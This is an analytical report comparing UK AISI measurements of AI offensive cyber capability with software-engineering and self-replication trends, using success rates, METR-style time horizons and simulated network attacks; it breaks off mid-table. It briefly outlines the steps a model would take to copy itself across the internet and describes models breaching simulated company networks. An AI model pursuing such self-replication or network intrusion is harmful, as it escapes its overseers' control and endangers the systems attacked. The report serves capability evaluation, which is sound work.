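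Even AISI's longest tasks no longer distinguished between the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports results on the six narrow tasks that the institute expected to take a human expert more than eight hours. Within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit.

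GPT-5.5 nevertheless failed about 29% of its attempts at expert tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. If the six long tasks belong to the same suite, the expert tasks it failed must take a human expert less than eight hours. Their difficulty for GPT-5.5 then came from something other than length, perhaps the need for specialised knowledge or an unusual idea. A cyber series sorted by task length and one sorted by experience can therefore saturate at different times, even when AISI builds both from the same tasks and models.

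AISI wrote in the May post that it was developing harder cyber tests, including new simulated networks and networks with active defences. Its later publications reflect that change, and the newest, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), reports results on a simulated network. AISI does not seem to have published narrow-task success rates by difficulty level for either model, so the last public expert-level score for a leading model is apparently GPT-5.5's, from April 2026.

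## UK software engineering success rates, set against the cyber series

AISI has published much less about software engineering than about cyber. Its main software series is a single chart in the Trends Report, covering models released between 2022 and October 2025. On tasks that would take a person more than an hour, the best success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 9% to 50% over almost the same period. The two rises look alike, but at least one other skill improved at a similar rate. The published figures are too coarse to show whether cyber or software improved faster.

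### Software tasks sorted by length

The software tasks come from UK AISI's autonomy evaluations, which test skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers or carry out AI research on its own. They are not a sample of everyday programming. AISI describes them as "well-scoped", which presumably means that the goal is clear from the start. AISI sorted the tasks into three groups by how long experts estimated each would take a human expert.

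| Time a human expert would need | Best success rate, late 2023 | Best success rate, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 15 minutes | Not printed | Not printed |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | Not printed | Not printed |
| More than 1 hour | Under 5% | 42% |

For the two shorter groups, UK AISI's only note on the chart is that success rates "have increased significantly since 2022". Like the cyber chart, this one has a best-so-far line for each group and doesn't name the models.

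The rise on the longest tasks, from 5% to 42%, is probably too large to be chance, although AISI doesn't state how many tasks are in each group. With only 10 tasks, the standard errors would be at most 7.3 points for the lower score and 16.5 points for the higher one, giving a combined error of √(7.3² + 16.5²) = 18 points. The rise of 37 points is about twice that. With 25 tasks, it would be more than three times the combined error.

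The longest group has no upper time limit, so some of its tasks may take a person much longer than the "hour-long" label in AISI's list of milestones suggests. A model could average 42% by finishing most of the one-hour tasks and none of the day-long ones, or by finishing a little under half of the tasks at every length. The average doesn't distinguish between these abilities.

The low starting point fits AISI's April 2024 tests, in which even the best models completed none of the long agent tasks.

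### Which field grew faster?

AISI printed success rates near both dates only for the apprentice cyber level, so that level is the natural one to compare with software. Daggers again mark calculated figures.

| | Apprentice cyber tasks | Software tasks over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Under 9%, late 2023 | Under 5%, late 2023 |
| End | 50%, Q3 2025 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Rise in percentage points† | 50 − 9 = 41 | 40 − 5 = 35 |
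| Odds at the start† | 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.099 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 |
| Odds at the end† | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 |
| Growth in odds† | 10.1-fold | 12.7-fold |

The cyber success rate rose more in percentage points, but the software success rate rose more in odds. This is because software started lower, and a small percentage-point gain from near zero multiplies the odds many times.

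The software figures are also limits rather than exact scores. The odds of success grew 16-fold if "under 5%" means 4%, and 66-fold if it means 1%. AISI wrote that models could "almost never" complete these tasks, which fits either number. The cyber starting point is more certain because AISI elsewhere gave it as 9%. Taken at face value, the odds grew more in software than in cyber.

Chance could easily produce that difference, though. The error in a growth in odds is easier to estimate using the logarithm of the odds, whose standard error is roughly the standard error of the success rate p divided by p(1 − p). With 25 apprentice tasks, this is at most 0.41 for the 50% score and 0.71 for the 9% score, which combine to √(0.41² + 0.71²) = 0.82. Since e^0.82 is about 2.3, growth within one standard error of the cyber figure runs from about 4-fold to about 23-fold. The true error is probably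 smaller, because the models attempted the same tasks, but the software figure of 12.7-fold is well within the range even before allowing for error in the software scores.

The comparison also depends on the end dates. Cyber rose 5.9 points per quarter over seven quarters, from the last quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The software rise took six or seven quarters, depending on what AISI meant by "mid-2025". Using the 42% printed on the chart, software gained 6.2 points per quarter over six quarters, or 5.3 over seven. So even cyber's lead in percentage points per quarter could disappear if the software series ended one quarter earlier.

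### Experience and length are different scales

AISI sorted the cyber tasks by experience and the software tasks by length, and no rule converts one into the other.

This makes the choice of groups somewhat arbitrary. Apprentice is the second-lowest of four cyber levels, while "more than an hour" is the top software group. Comparing the hardest group in each field would make software seem far ahead, although the expert cyber tasks may simply be harder. In mid-2025, models had only just completed their first expert cyber task, but they were succeeding on 42% of the longest software tasks.

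The mix of tasks within a group matters too. Suppose that a newer model has 20 times an older model's odds of success on every task, and that both attempt two invented sets:

| Invented task set | Older model | Newer model | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform set, all tasks equally hard | 4.8% | 50.0% | 20-fold |
| Mixed set, easier half | 9.1% | 66.7% | 20-fold |
| Mixed set, harder half | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20-fold |
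| Mixed set, average | 4.6% | 34.3% | 11-fold |

The improvement is the same on every task, but the average for the mixed set grows only about half as much because the harder half still adds almost nothing to the newer model's average. A difference between 10-fold and 13-fold growth could therefore come entirely from how AISI grouped the tasks. The software group has no upper limit on task length, so it may be the more mixed of the two. If so, its figure understates the growth on individual tasks. But apprentice tasks also cover several kinds of attack and could vary just as much.

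A fair comparison needs one scale for both fields. AISI estimates how long its cyber tasks take humans, and the Trends Report presented the growing length of those tasks as the same trend appearing in another domain. By mid-2025, models could complete cyber tasks of just over an hour about half the time. That is close to the 42% average on software tasks of more than an hour, so the two fields were probably at similar levels by then, though this doesn't show that they grew at the same rate.

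### Other skills rose too

If cyber and software skills had a special connection, their growth trends should be more similar to each other than to those of other skills. The Trends Report includes results that can help check this, from a benchmark called RepliBench. It tests simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet: obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtain computing power, install itself on that hardware and keep running.

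On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the second quarter of 2025, two models exceeded 60%. Calculated at 5% and 60%, the odds of success grew 28.5-fold, from 0.053 to 1.5. This series starts earlier than the other two, so the table shows growth per quarter for all three. In the cyber series, for example, the odds grew 10.1-fold over seven quarters. The seventh root of 10.1 is 1.39, so the odds grew 39% per quarter.

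| Series | Quarters† | Points gained per quarter† | Growth in odds per quarter† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice cyber tasks | 7 | 5.9 | 39% |
| Software tasks over an hour | 6 or 7 | 5.8 or 5.0 | 53% or 44% |
| Self-replication tasks | 9 | 6.1 | 45% |

A reader could not pick out cyber and software as the related pair without the labels. The self-replication figures are also limits and have their own errors, so the exact order means little. But self-replication rose about as fast as cyber and software, so the similar rise in those two is weak evidence of a special link between them.

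Self-replication is an imperfect control, however, because installing software on a remote computer and keeping it running uses much of the same knowledge as software engineering and network attacks. AISI also counts simplified self-replication among its autonomy skills, the category it took the software tasks from, and doesn't state whether the self-replication and software series share any tasks. Some RepliBench tasks need other abilities, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require. Still, the overlap could make the three series look more alike than series for three unrelated skills would.

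AISI's biology questions make a cleaner control because they involve no programming. Experts with PhDs averaged 38% on them. Models scored about 40% below that in 2022, or roughly 23%, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above it, or roughly 61%. The odds of a correct answer grew about fivefold in three years, or around 15% per quarter, much more slowly than in the other series. This suggests that performance on multi-step tasks with tools rose together across fields, and faster than performance on answering questions. The cyber and software trends may resemble each other mainly because both measure tasks of that kind.

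Scores for individual models would be stronger evidence. In the Trends Report, AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how well their safeguards resisted attacks in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² of 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31 in size). AISI could plot cyber scores against software scores in the same way, but it would need to allow for release dates, because newer models do better at both.

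### Software results from 2026

AISI does not seem to have updated its software chart since December 2025. It planned to publish the Trends Report regularly, but the posts listed on its website up to late October 2026 include no second edition. One post, from October, covers whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. That test requires programming, but it was designed to inform controls on access to those tools. When AISI compared its cyber trend with progress in software in May 2026, it used figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead of its own. It called software engineering "a skillset related to cyber, but broader".

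AISI researchers published new software scores in a study of token budgets, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on two public software benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of demanding problems from real software projects. When the models learned after each submission whether it was correct, they succeeded in 65.8% of attempts at TerminalBench tasks and 68.7% of attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. These scores don't extend the Trends Report series, because the tasks are different and the models could keep submitting new answers.

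The study's comparison of older and newer models is more useful. The researchers counted a task as "unlocked" if a model solved it in at least two separate attempts. They defined "reach" as how much the chance of unlocking a task rose with each model generation, and estimated it taking the task's difficulty into account. "Reliability" is how often a model solves the tasks it has unlocked. They applied the same analysis to 71 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, using ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The table gives the estimated effect of a newer generation, and larger numbers mean more improvement.

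| Benchmark | Field | Tasks | Effect on reach | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 0.631 | 0.605 |
| AISI narrow cyber tasks | Cyber | 71 | 0.488 | 0.218 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 86 | 0.248 | 0.146 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 0.188 | 0.223 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 100 | 0.097 | 0.009 (not significant) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 100 | 0.035 | 0.102 |

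Cyber improved more than either software benchmark in both reach and efficiency, the number of tokens a model needs for a task it can solve. The gain in reach was twice as large for cyber as for TerminalBench and 14 times as large as for SWE-Bench Pro. On this evidence, the two fields improved at different rates during that year.

But the two software benchmarks also differ greatly from each other. Their reach differs by 0.213, almost as much as the difference of 0.240 between cyber and TerminalBench. Improvement on TerminalBench was more similar to improvement on cyber tasks because in both, newer models made their biggest gains in reach on the harder tasks, while SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern of that kind. One possible reason is that many cyber tasks, like those in TerminalBench, consist of exploring a computer system through a command line. Whether cyber trends match software engineering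 trends may depend on which kind of software engineering the test measures.

Several differences between the tests could have exaggerated cyber's lead. McFadyen and colleagues took the cyber results from earlier AISI work, where models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, compared with 10 million on TerminalBench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The cyber results also included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in AISI's cyber tests, which the researchers did not test on software engineering. The two groups of models only partly overlap, so the size of a "generation" may differ between them.

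Four models were tested on both the narrow cyber tasks and the software benchmarks: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Comparing only these four would remove the difference in models, but four is a very small sample. Progress was also uneven within benchmarks. In its July 2026 post on the same line of research, AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set, so a higher average doesn't guarantee improvement on a particular kind of attack or repair.

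### Is cyber ability a by-product of general progress?

News reports differ on how firmly AISI linked the GPT-5.5 result to general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. According to Digital Watch, AISI said that if cyber ability is a by-product of those gains, further cyber gains could follow quickly. The Decoder reported that AISI had concluded that cyber ability was a by-product of those gains, rather than of explicit training in cyber skills.

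If cyber ability is a by-product, rules about cyber training would do little to limit the risk, because a developer could still produce a model that is good at attacking computers without ever training it to do so.

The conditional version fits the evidence better. The support in both reports is that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have a similar cyber level. This doesn't show where the gains came from, and neither report mentions a software score.

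Software and self-replication scores rose along with cyber scores from 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with the by-product explanation. This is weak evidence, because the scores could also have risen together if developers had trained their models on each skill separately.

The 2026 study suggests that, if cyber ability is a by-product, coding may not be its main source. Newer models improved much more on cyber tasks than on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark closest to ordinary software repair. They improved most on mathematics, which might mean that reasoning is the shared cause. The mathematics result is uncertain, though, because it rests on 12 tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

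A more direct test would compare a general model with a version that has extra training in coding. If coding ability drives cyber ability, the coding version should also be better at cyber attacks. AISI came close to running this test, since three of the ten models in its cyber set were OpenAI's Codex models, which are specialised for coding. But it tested GPT-5.2 Codex on the cyber tasks and the general GPT-5.2 only on the other benchmarks.

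Software engineering scores for the models whose cyber results jumped would also help show whether better coding explains the gains. The Trends Report gives too few of these scores for earlier models, and AISI does not seem to have published any for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly equal in software engineering, better coding would be unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between them on expert cyber tasks.

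## Doubling times for the length of cyber and software tasks

Time horizons measure tasks by how long a human expert would need, which puts cyber and software tasks on a common scale. The two trends look similar. AISI estimated that since late 2024 the length of tasks that leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months for cyber and every 4.2 months for software. This seems to be the most direct comparison of the two trends that either institute has published.

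However, the software figure comes from METR's tasks, some of which are cyber tasks. Comparisons over other periods also show the length of software tasks growing up to twice as fast as that of cyber tasks.

### How task times become a doubling time

METR developed the time-horizon method. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, described its original version.

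The first step is to time people with relevant skills on each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two engineers take 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts every task several times, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. METR's standard formula is

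ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by e^(−β). The fit chooses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as a form of item response theory that uses human time to predict how hard a task is.

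The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(t₅₀) = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4 and ln 4 is 1.39, so log₂(t₈₀) = (α − 1.39)/β. For an invented model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Task length | log₂(t) | α − β log₂(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
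| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |

The model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 2^((3.6 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 13 minutes. The fivefold difference is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that led the field when they came out, and to fit a straight line to the points. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) per year.

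In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings in 32 months, for an average of one doubling every 4.9 months. The trend line METR fitted to all its models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months. Using two end points instead of a fitted line therefore changes the result by about half a month, as much as the gap between AISI's cyber and software figures.

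A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always solve some two-hour tasks and never solve others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of each length are in the set.

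### AISI's cyber estimates

In its first published estimate, made in November 2025, UK AISI put the doubling time at eight months. The chart in its Trends Report shows the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Doubling every eight months for 27 months would make the horizon 2^(27/8), or 10.4, times as long, for example from 7 minutes to 73. UK AISI called the eight months an "estimated upper bound", so growth could have been faster.

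In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The table shows the main estimates as yearly growth. A dagger marks a calculated figure.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year† |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber since late 2024, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

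The small difference between doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months compounds. After two years, the cyber horizon would be 34 times its starting length and the software horizon 53 times.

AISI described the drop in doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration. Differences between the two estimates may explain some of it. The Trends Report's chart starts in early 2023, whereas the later estimate starts when reasoning models appeared. The task times may also have changed. The Trends Report relied on expert estimates, but by May 2026 AISI had timed people on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks. Still, a real acceleration is plausible, because METR's software trend also steepens when it is fitted only to later models. Its doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

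Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both cyber trends. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart, on which the two models break sharply upward and have very wide error ranges. This is because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, and both models solved nearly all the long tasks. When a model rarely fails on the longest tasks, the curve has to extend beyond the data to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 80%. AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

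### Why AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens

AISI gave every model at most 2.5 million tokens per cyber task for these estimates. The limit keeps one important condition the same for older and newer models. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. However, the limit and AISI's simple scaffold both lead the estimates to understate what models can do.

The token limit probably also makes cyber growth look slower than it is, because newer models benefit most from extra tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the 50% cyber horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, raised the budget from two to ten million tokens. That is a 3.4-fold increase, or about 1.8 doublings.

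If the newest model in AISI's February estimate gained as much from a larger budget, and the models from late 2024 gained nothing, the cyber doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 3.0. Over 15 months, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives 3.2 doublings, and the larger budget would add 1.8, for a total of 5.0. This is an extreme case, since older models would probably gain something too. But even a third of that effect would reduce the cyber doubling time to about 4.0 months, slightly shorter than the one for software.

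METR also limits tokens, but it checks whether each model had enough, so its software horizons are probably closer to the models' full ability than AISI's cyber horizons are.

### The software figure

AISI calculated the 4.2-month doubling time itself from METR's 80% horizons for leading models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview and excluding Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview lowers the figure to 4.0 months. AISI noted that METR had tested a slightly different selection of models. The two figures are otherwise well matched, because both use the 80% horizon, start in late 2024 and stop before Mythos Preview.

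But the two series are not independent, because METR's "software" suite includes cyber tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of the original suite's 170 tasks from HCAST, which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. The other tasks were 66 very short software tasks and 7 long machine-learning tasks. According to *Think Fast* (2026), one of the published HCAST tasks is a capture-the-flag exercise in SQL injection, the kind of attack in the login example.

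The exact share of cyber tasks in METR's suite is unclear. In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks and added 73 from HCAST, for a total of 228. If all the cyber tasks come from HCAST, at most 155 to 170 of the 228 (68–75%) could be cyber. The real share must be much lower, since HCAST also covers three other fields. If the four fields were equally large, cyber would make up about 18% of the suite.

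This overlap makes the trends look more alike, but probably not by much. A rough calculation assumes that METR's growth rate is the share-weighted average of the rates for its cyber and other tasks, and that its cyber tasks follow AISI's trend. METR's doubling time of 4.2 months equals 0.238 doublings per month, and AISI's 4.7 months equals 0.213. With an 18% cyber share, METR's other tasks would grow by (0.238 − 0.18 × 0.213) / 0.82 = 0.244 doublings per month, or one every 4.1 months. Even with a 50% share, they would double every 3.8 months.

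Cyber tasks can influence results more at some task lengths than at others. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six tasks in the original suite took people between two and four hours, and that most of those came from capture-the-flag contests. A developer that trained its model on such contests could have raised the model's measured software horizon without making the model better at programming.

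AISI uses METR's method, and METR now runs its tests on Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI built. This makes the comparison more consistent, but a flaw in the method or the framework could affect both series in the same way.

### How uncertain the match is

To check whether the cyber trend depended on any single model, AISI left out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. This range shows the effect of removing one model, but not how far the estimate might move with a different sample of models, as a confidence interval would.

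Statisticians can use such leave-one-out results to estimate a standard error, with a method called the jackknife:

standard error = √( (n − 1)/n × Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² )

Here n is the number of models, Dᵢ is the doubling time without model i, and D̄ is the average of these doubling times. AISI gave only the lowest and highest values. The standard error is smallest if all the other values lie halfway between these two, at 4.55 months. The sum of squared differences is then 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. With five models, the standard error would be at least √(0.8 × 0.405) = 0.57 months, and with more models it would be slightly larger. The range within two standard errors of 4.7 months is roughly 3.6 to 5.8 months. On this evidence, the doubling time could be somewhat shorter in cyber than in software, or more than a third longer.

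The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that leaving out models doesn't capture. When METR updated its suite in January, it kept most of the old tasks, yet its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, or by 19%. That change is larger than the 11% gap between 4.7 and 4.2 months. AISI's suite has especially few long tasks, with six of eight hours or more.

Human task times are another weak point. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If every time in a suite were too long by the same factor, the horizons would also be too long, but the doubling time would not change. It would change if the error grew with task length. For example, suppose experts judged 15-minute tasks correctly but estimated that four-hour tasks would take eight hours. A rise in the horizon from 15 minutes to four hours,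 which is four doublings, would then be measured as five, and a measured doubling time of 4.7 months should be 5.9.

Both suites have the fewest measured human times for their long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few human times for its six such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that, across all lengths, 29% of METR's tasks rely on an expert's estimate, compared with up to two-thirds of AISI's.

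### The Lyptus study and other periods

In 2026, Lyptus Research independently estimated growth in the length of cyber tasks, using METR's method on 291 tasks, with ten professional security specialists taking part. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its finding that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, with horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

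With a doubling time of 5.7 months, horizons grow 4.3-fold per year. This is slower than AISI's 4.7-month doubling time but within the rough range of 3.6 to 5.8 months. The Lyptus figure also starts earlier in 2024. The study therefore supports AISI's finding that cyber horizons were doubling about twice a year before Mythos Preview.

It gives less support to the match with software. The table compares cyber and software estimates for similar periods at the same success rate.

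| Models and success rate | Cyber | Software | Cyber ÷ software† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, 50% | 9.8 months (Lyptus) | 6.5 months (METR) | 1.5 |
| Since 2023, 50% | Up to 8 months (UK AISI) | 4.3 months (METR) | Up to 1.9 |
| Since 2024, 50% | 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 2.9 months (METR) | 2.0 |
| Since late 2024, 80% | 4.7 months (AISI) | 4.2 months (AISI, from METR's data) | 1.1 |

The length of software tasks grew faster than that of cyber tasks in every row, and the two rates match closely only in the last row. Chance variation in METR's figure alone is unlikely to explain the gap for 2023, since the figure's 95% confidence interval is 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months. But AISI's eight months is an upper bound, so the true gap could be smaller.

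The last two rows may differ partly because their trends start at different times. A trend that starts in early 2024 includes the arrival of reasoning models later that year, while AISI's comparison begins with them. If reasoning models lengthened software horizons more than cyber horizons, software horizons would have grown much faster than cyber horizons over the longer period but only slightly faster over the shorter one.

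Whether the horizon is measured at 50% or 80% success could also matter. METR fits a separate β for each model, so the two horizons can grow at different rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file, shows that between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold, from 4.9 to 12.0 hours, but the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold, from 49 to 70 minutes. Opus 4.6's success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer. This is only one pair of models, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Even so, the match at 80% might not hold at 50%, and AISI published its February estimate only for 80%.

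METR's estimate of 2.9 months is uncertain because it predates Opus 4.6 and a correction that METR made to its measurements in March 2026. The earlier finding that cyber performance improved more than performance on two software benchmarks between 2025 and 2026 also suggests that software was not consistently improving faster. It is therefore safer to say only that both horizons doubled every few months.

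### Which field has the longer horizons?

Two trends can grow at the same rate while one stays behind the other. If cyber horizons were always half as long as software horizons, and both doubled every 4.5 months, cyber horizons would reach any given length 4.5 months after software horizons. Governments could then use software results as some warning of cyber capabilities.

Published figures allow a rough comparison for two models:

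| Model and success rate | Cyber horizon | Software horizon | Software ÷ cyber† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80% | 16 minutes (AISI) | 20–33 minutes† | 1.3–2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 3.2 hours (Lyptus) | 12.0 hours (Metavert) | 3.8 |

The software range for Sonnet 4.5 is an estimate. METR measured the model's 50% horizon on the original tasks at 122 minutes with its old testing software and 164 minutes with Inspect. The 80% horizon is usually about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it was a sixth. Dividing 122 by 6 and 164 by 5 gives an estimated 80% horizon of 20 to 33 minutes.

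If task length doubles every 4.2 to 4.7 months, the Sonnet figures would put cyber about one to five months behind software. For Opus 4.6, the gap is 1.9 doublings, or about 8 to 11 months at a doubling time of 4.2 to 5.7 months.

Token budgets could account for much of that lag. The Lyptus horizon for Opus 4.6 comes from tests with a two-million-token budget. If ten million tokens helped Opus 4.6 as much as they helped GPT-5.3-Codex, its cyber horizon would be 3.2 × 3.4 = 10.9 hours, close to METR's 12.0. The studies also timed different people to set their scales, and METR's contractors may have been slower or faster at software tasks than the security specialists were at cyber tasks.

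An earlier study shows how unreliable such levels are. Sean Peters, who later helped set up Lyptus, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in mid-2025. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about five months, close to the later 5.7, but put the best models' 50% horizon at only six minutes. Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours by February 2026 would take five doublings in about eight months, or one every 1.6 months, far faster than either study's trend. Most of the jump must therefore come from changes in the tests. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports that the first study gave models only one attempt per task. Changes of this kind seem to affect doubling times less than the horizons themselves.

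The same growth in horizons can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A model's horizon can therefore grow tenfold, from 3 to 30 minutes, with little improvement in ability, while another tenfold rise, to 5 hours, requires much more.

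Sonnet 4.5's 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes lies in that range. If cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the rapid growth in cyber horizons since late 2024 may have been easy to achieve. If cyber horizons are shorter than software horizons, they would also cross the flat stretch later, which could make cyber growth seem to speed up after software growth had slowed. AISI does not seem to have published the results for individual tasks needed to test this.

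### Updates since May 2026

Neither series seems to have a new doubling time after May 2026. METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR lists GPT-5.5 as having no horizon, so the software data cannot be used to check whether the model made the same jump in software as in cyber. When Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October, the last logged update was still the one from May.

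AISI's July comparison of open-weight and closed models gave no new doubling time. In December, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network, the institute was more confident than in May that progress had sped up. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". This supports the idea that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 began a faster trend, but success on one network doesn't give a doubling time to compare with the one for software tasks.

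The 80% horizon may be easier to extend. If METR's 80% horizon had kept doubling every 4.2 months from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, it would have reached about six hours by December, within the range that METR considers reliable. At the same rate, the 50% horizon would have grown from 12 hours to over 60 hours, more than twice the length of the longest tasks in the original suite.

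## Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's longest narrow task would take a human expert 12 hours. To test longer attacks, the institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must complete many linked steps. In April 2026 a model finished one of these attacks for the first time, and by December two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed. It is unclear whether software engineering improved as suddenly, because no institute seems to have published a software test of similar length for the same models.

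### What a range tests

In a narrow task, the model attacks one self-contained system and finishes when it finds the flag. In a range, it starts with access to a network and has to move through it. It may need something from one machine to reach the next, so it has to keep track of what it has found, decide where to go and recover from dead ends. The AISI talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* criticised traditional capture-the-flag tests because they are unrealistic, are limited in complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

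AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts without login details and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the attack has seven steps. Neither range has active defenders or penalizes a model for setting off an alarm.

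AISI reports how many attempts reach the end and how many steps a model completes on average. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit used for the cyber time horizons.

In May, AISI explained that it did not use ranges to estimate time horizons because it had only two. Ranges also seem to be much harder than their length implies. GPT-5.5 succeeded in almost every attempt at the narrow tasks of eight to 12 hours, but completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose its success rate on 12-hour tasks was 95%, and that β, the steepness of the time-horizon curve, was 0.6, as in the earlier invented example. The log odds of success at 12 hours are then 2.94. A 20-hour task is log₂(20/12) = 0.74 doublings longer, so the log odds fall by 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44 to 2.50, which is a success rate of 92%.

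Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, still far below 92%. The rate is probably lower because a range is one long chain of steps, and a single unsolved step can block everything after it.

### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The table lists the results by the date AISI reported them. A "checkpoint" is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. A dagger marks a figure inferred from AISI's statements, and a dash means AISI's posts give no figure in their text.

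| Model | Reported | The Last Ones completed | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower completed |
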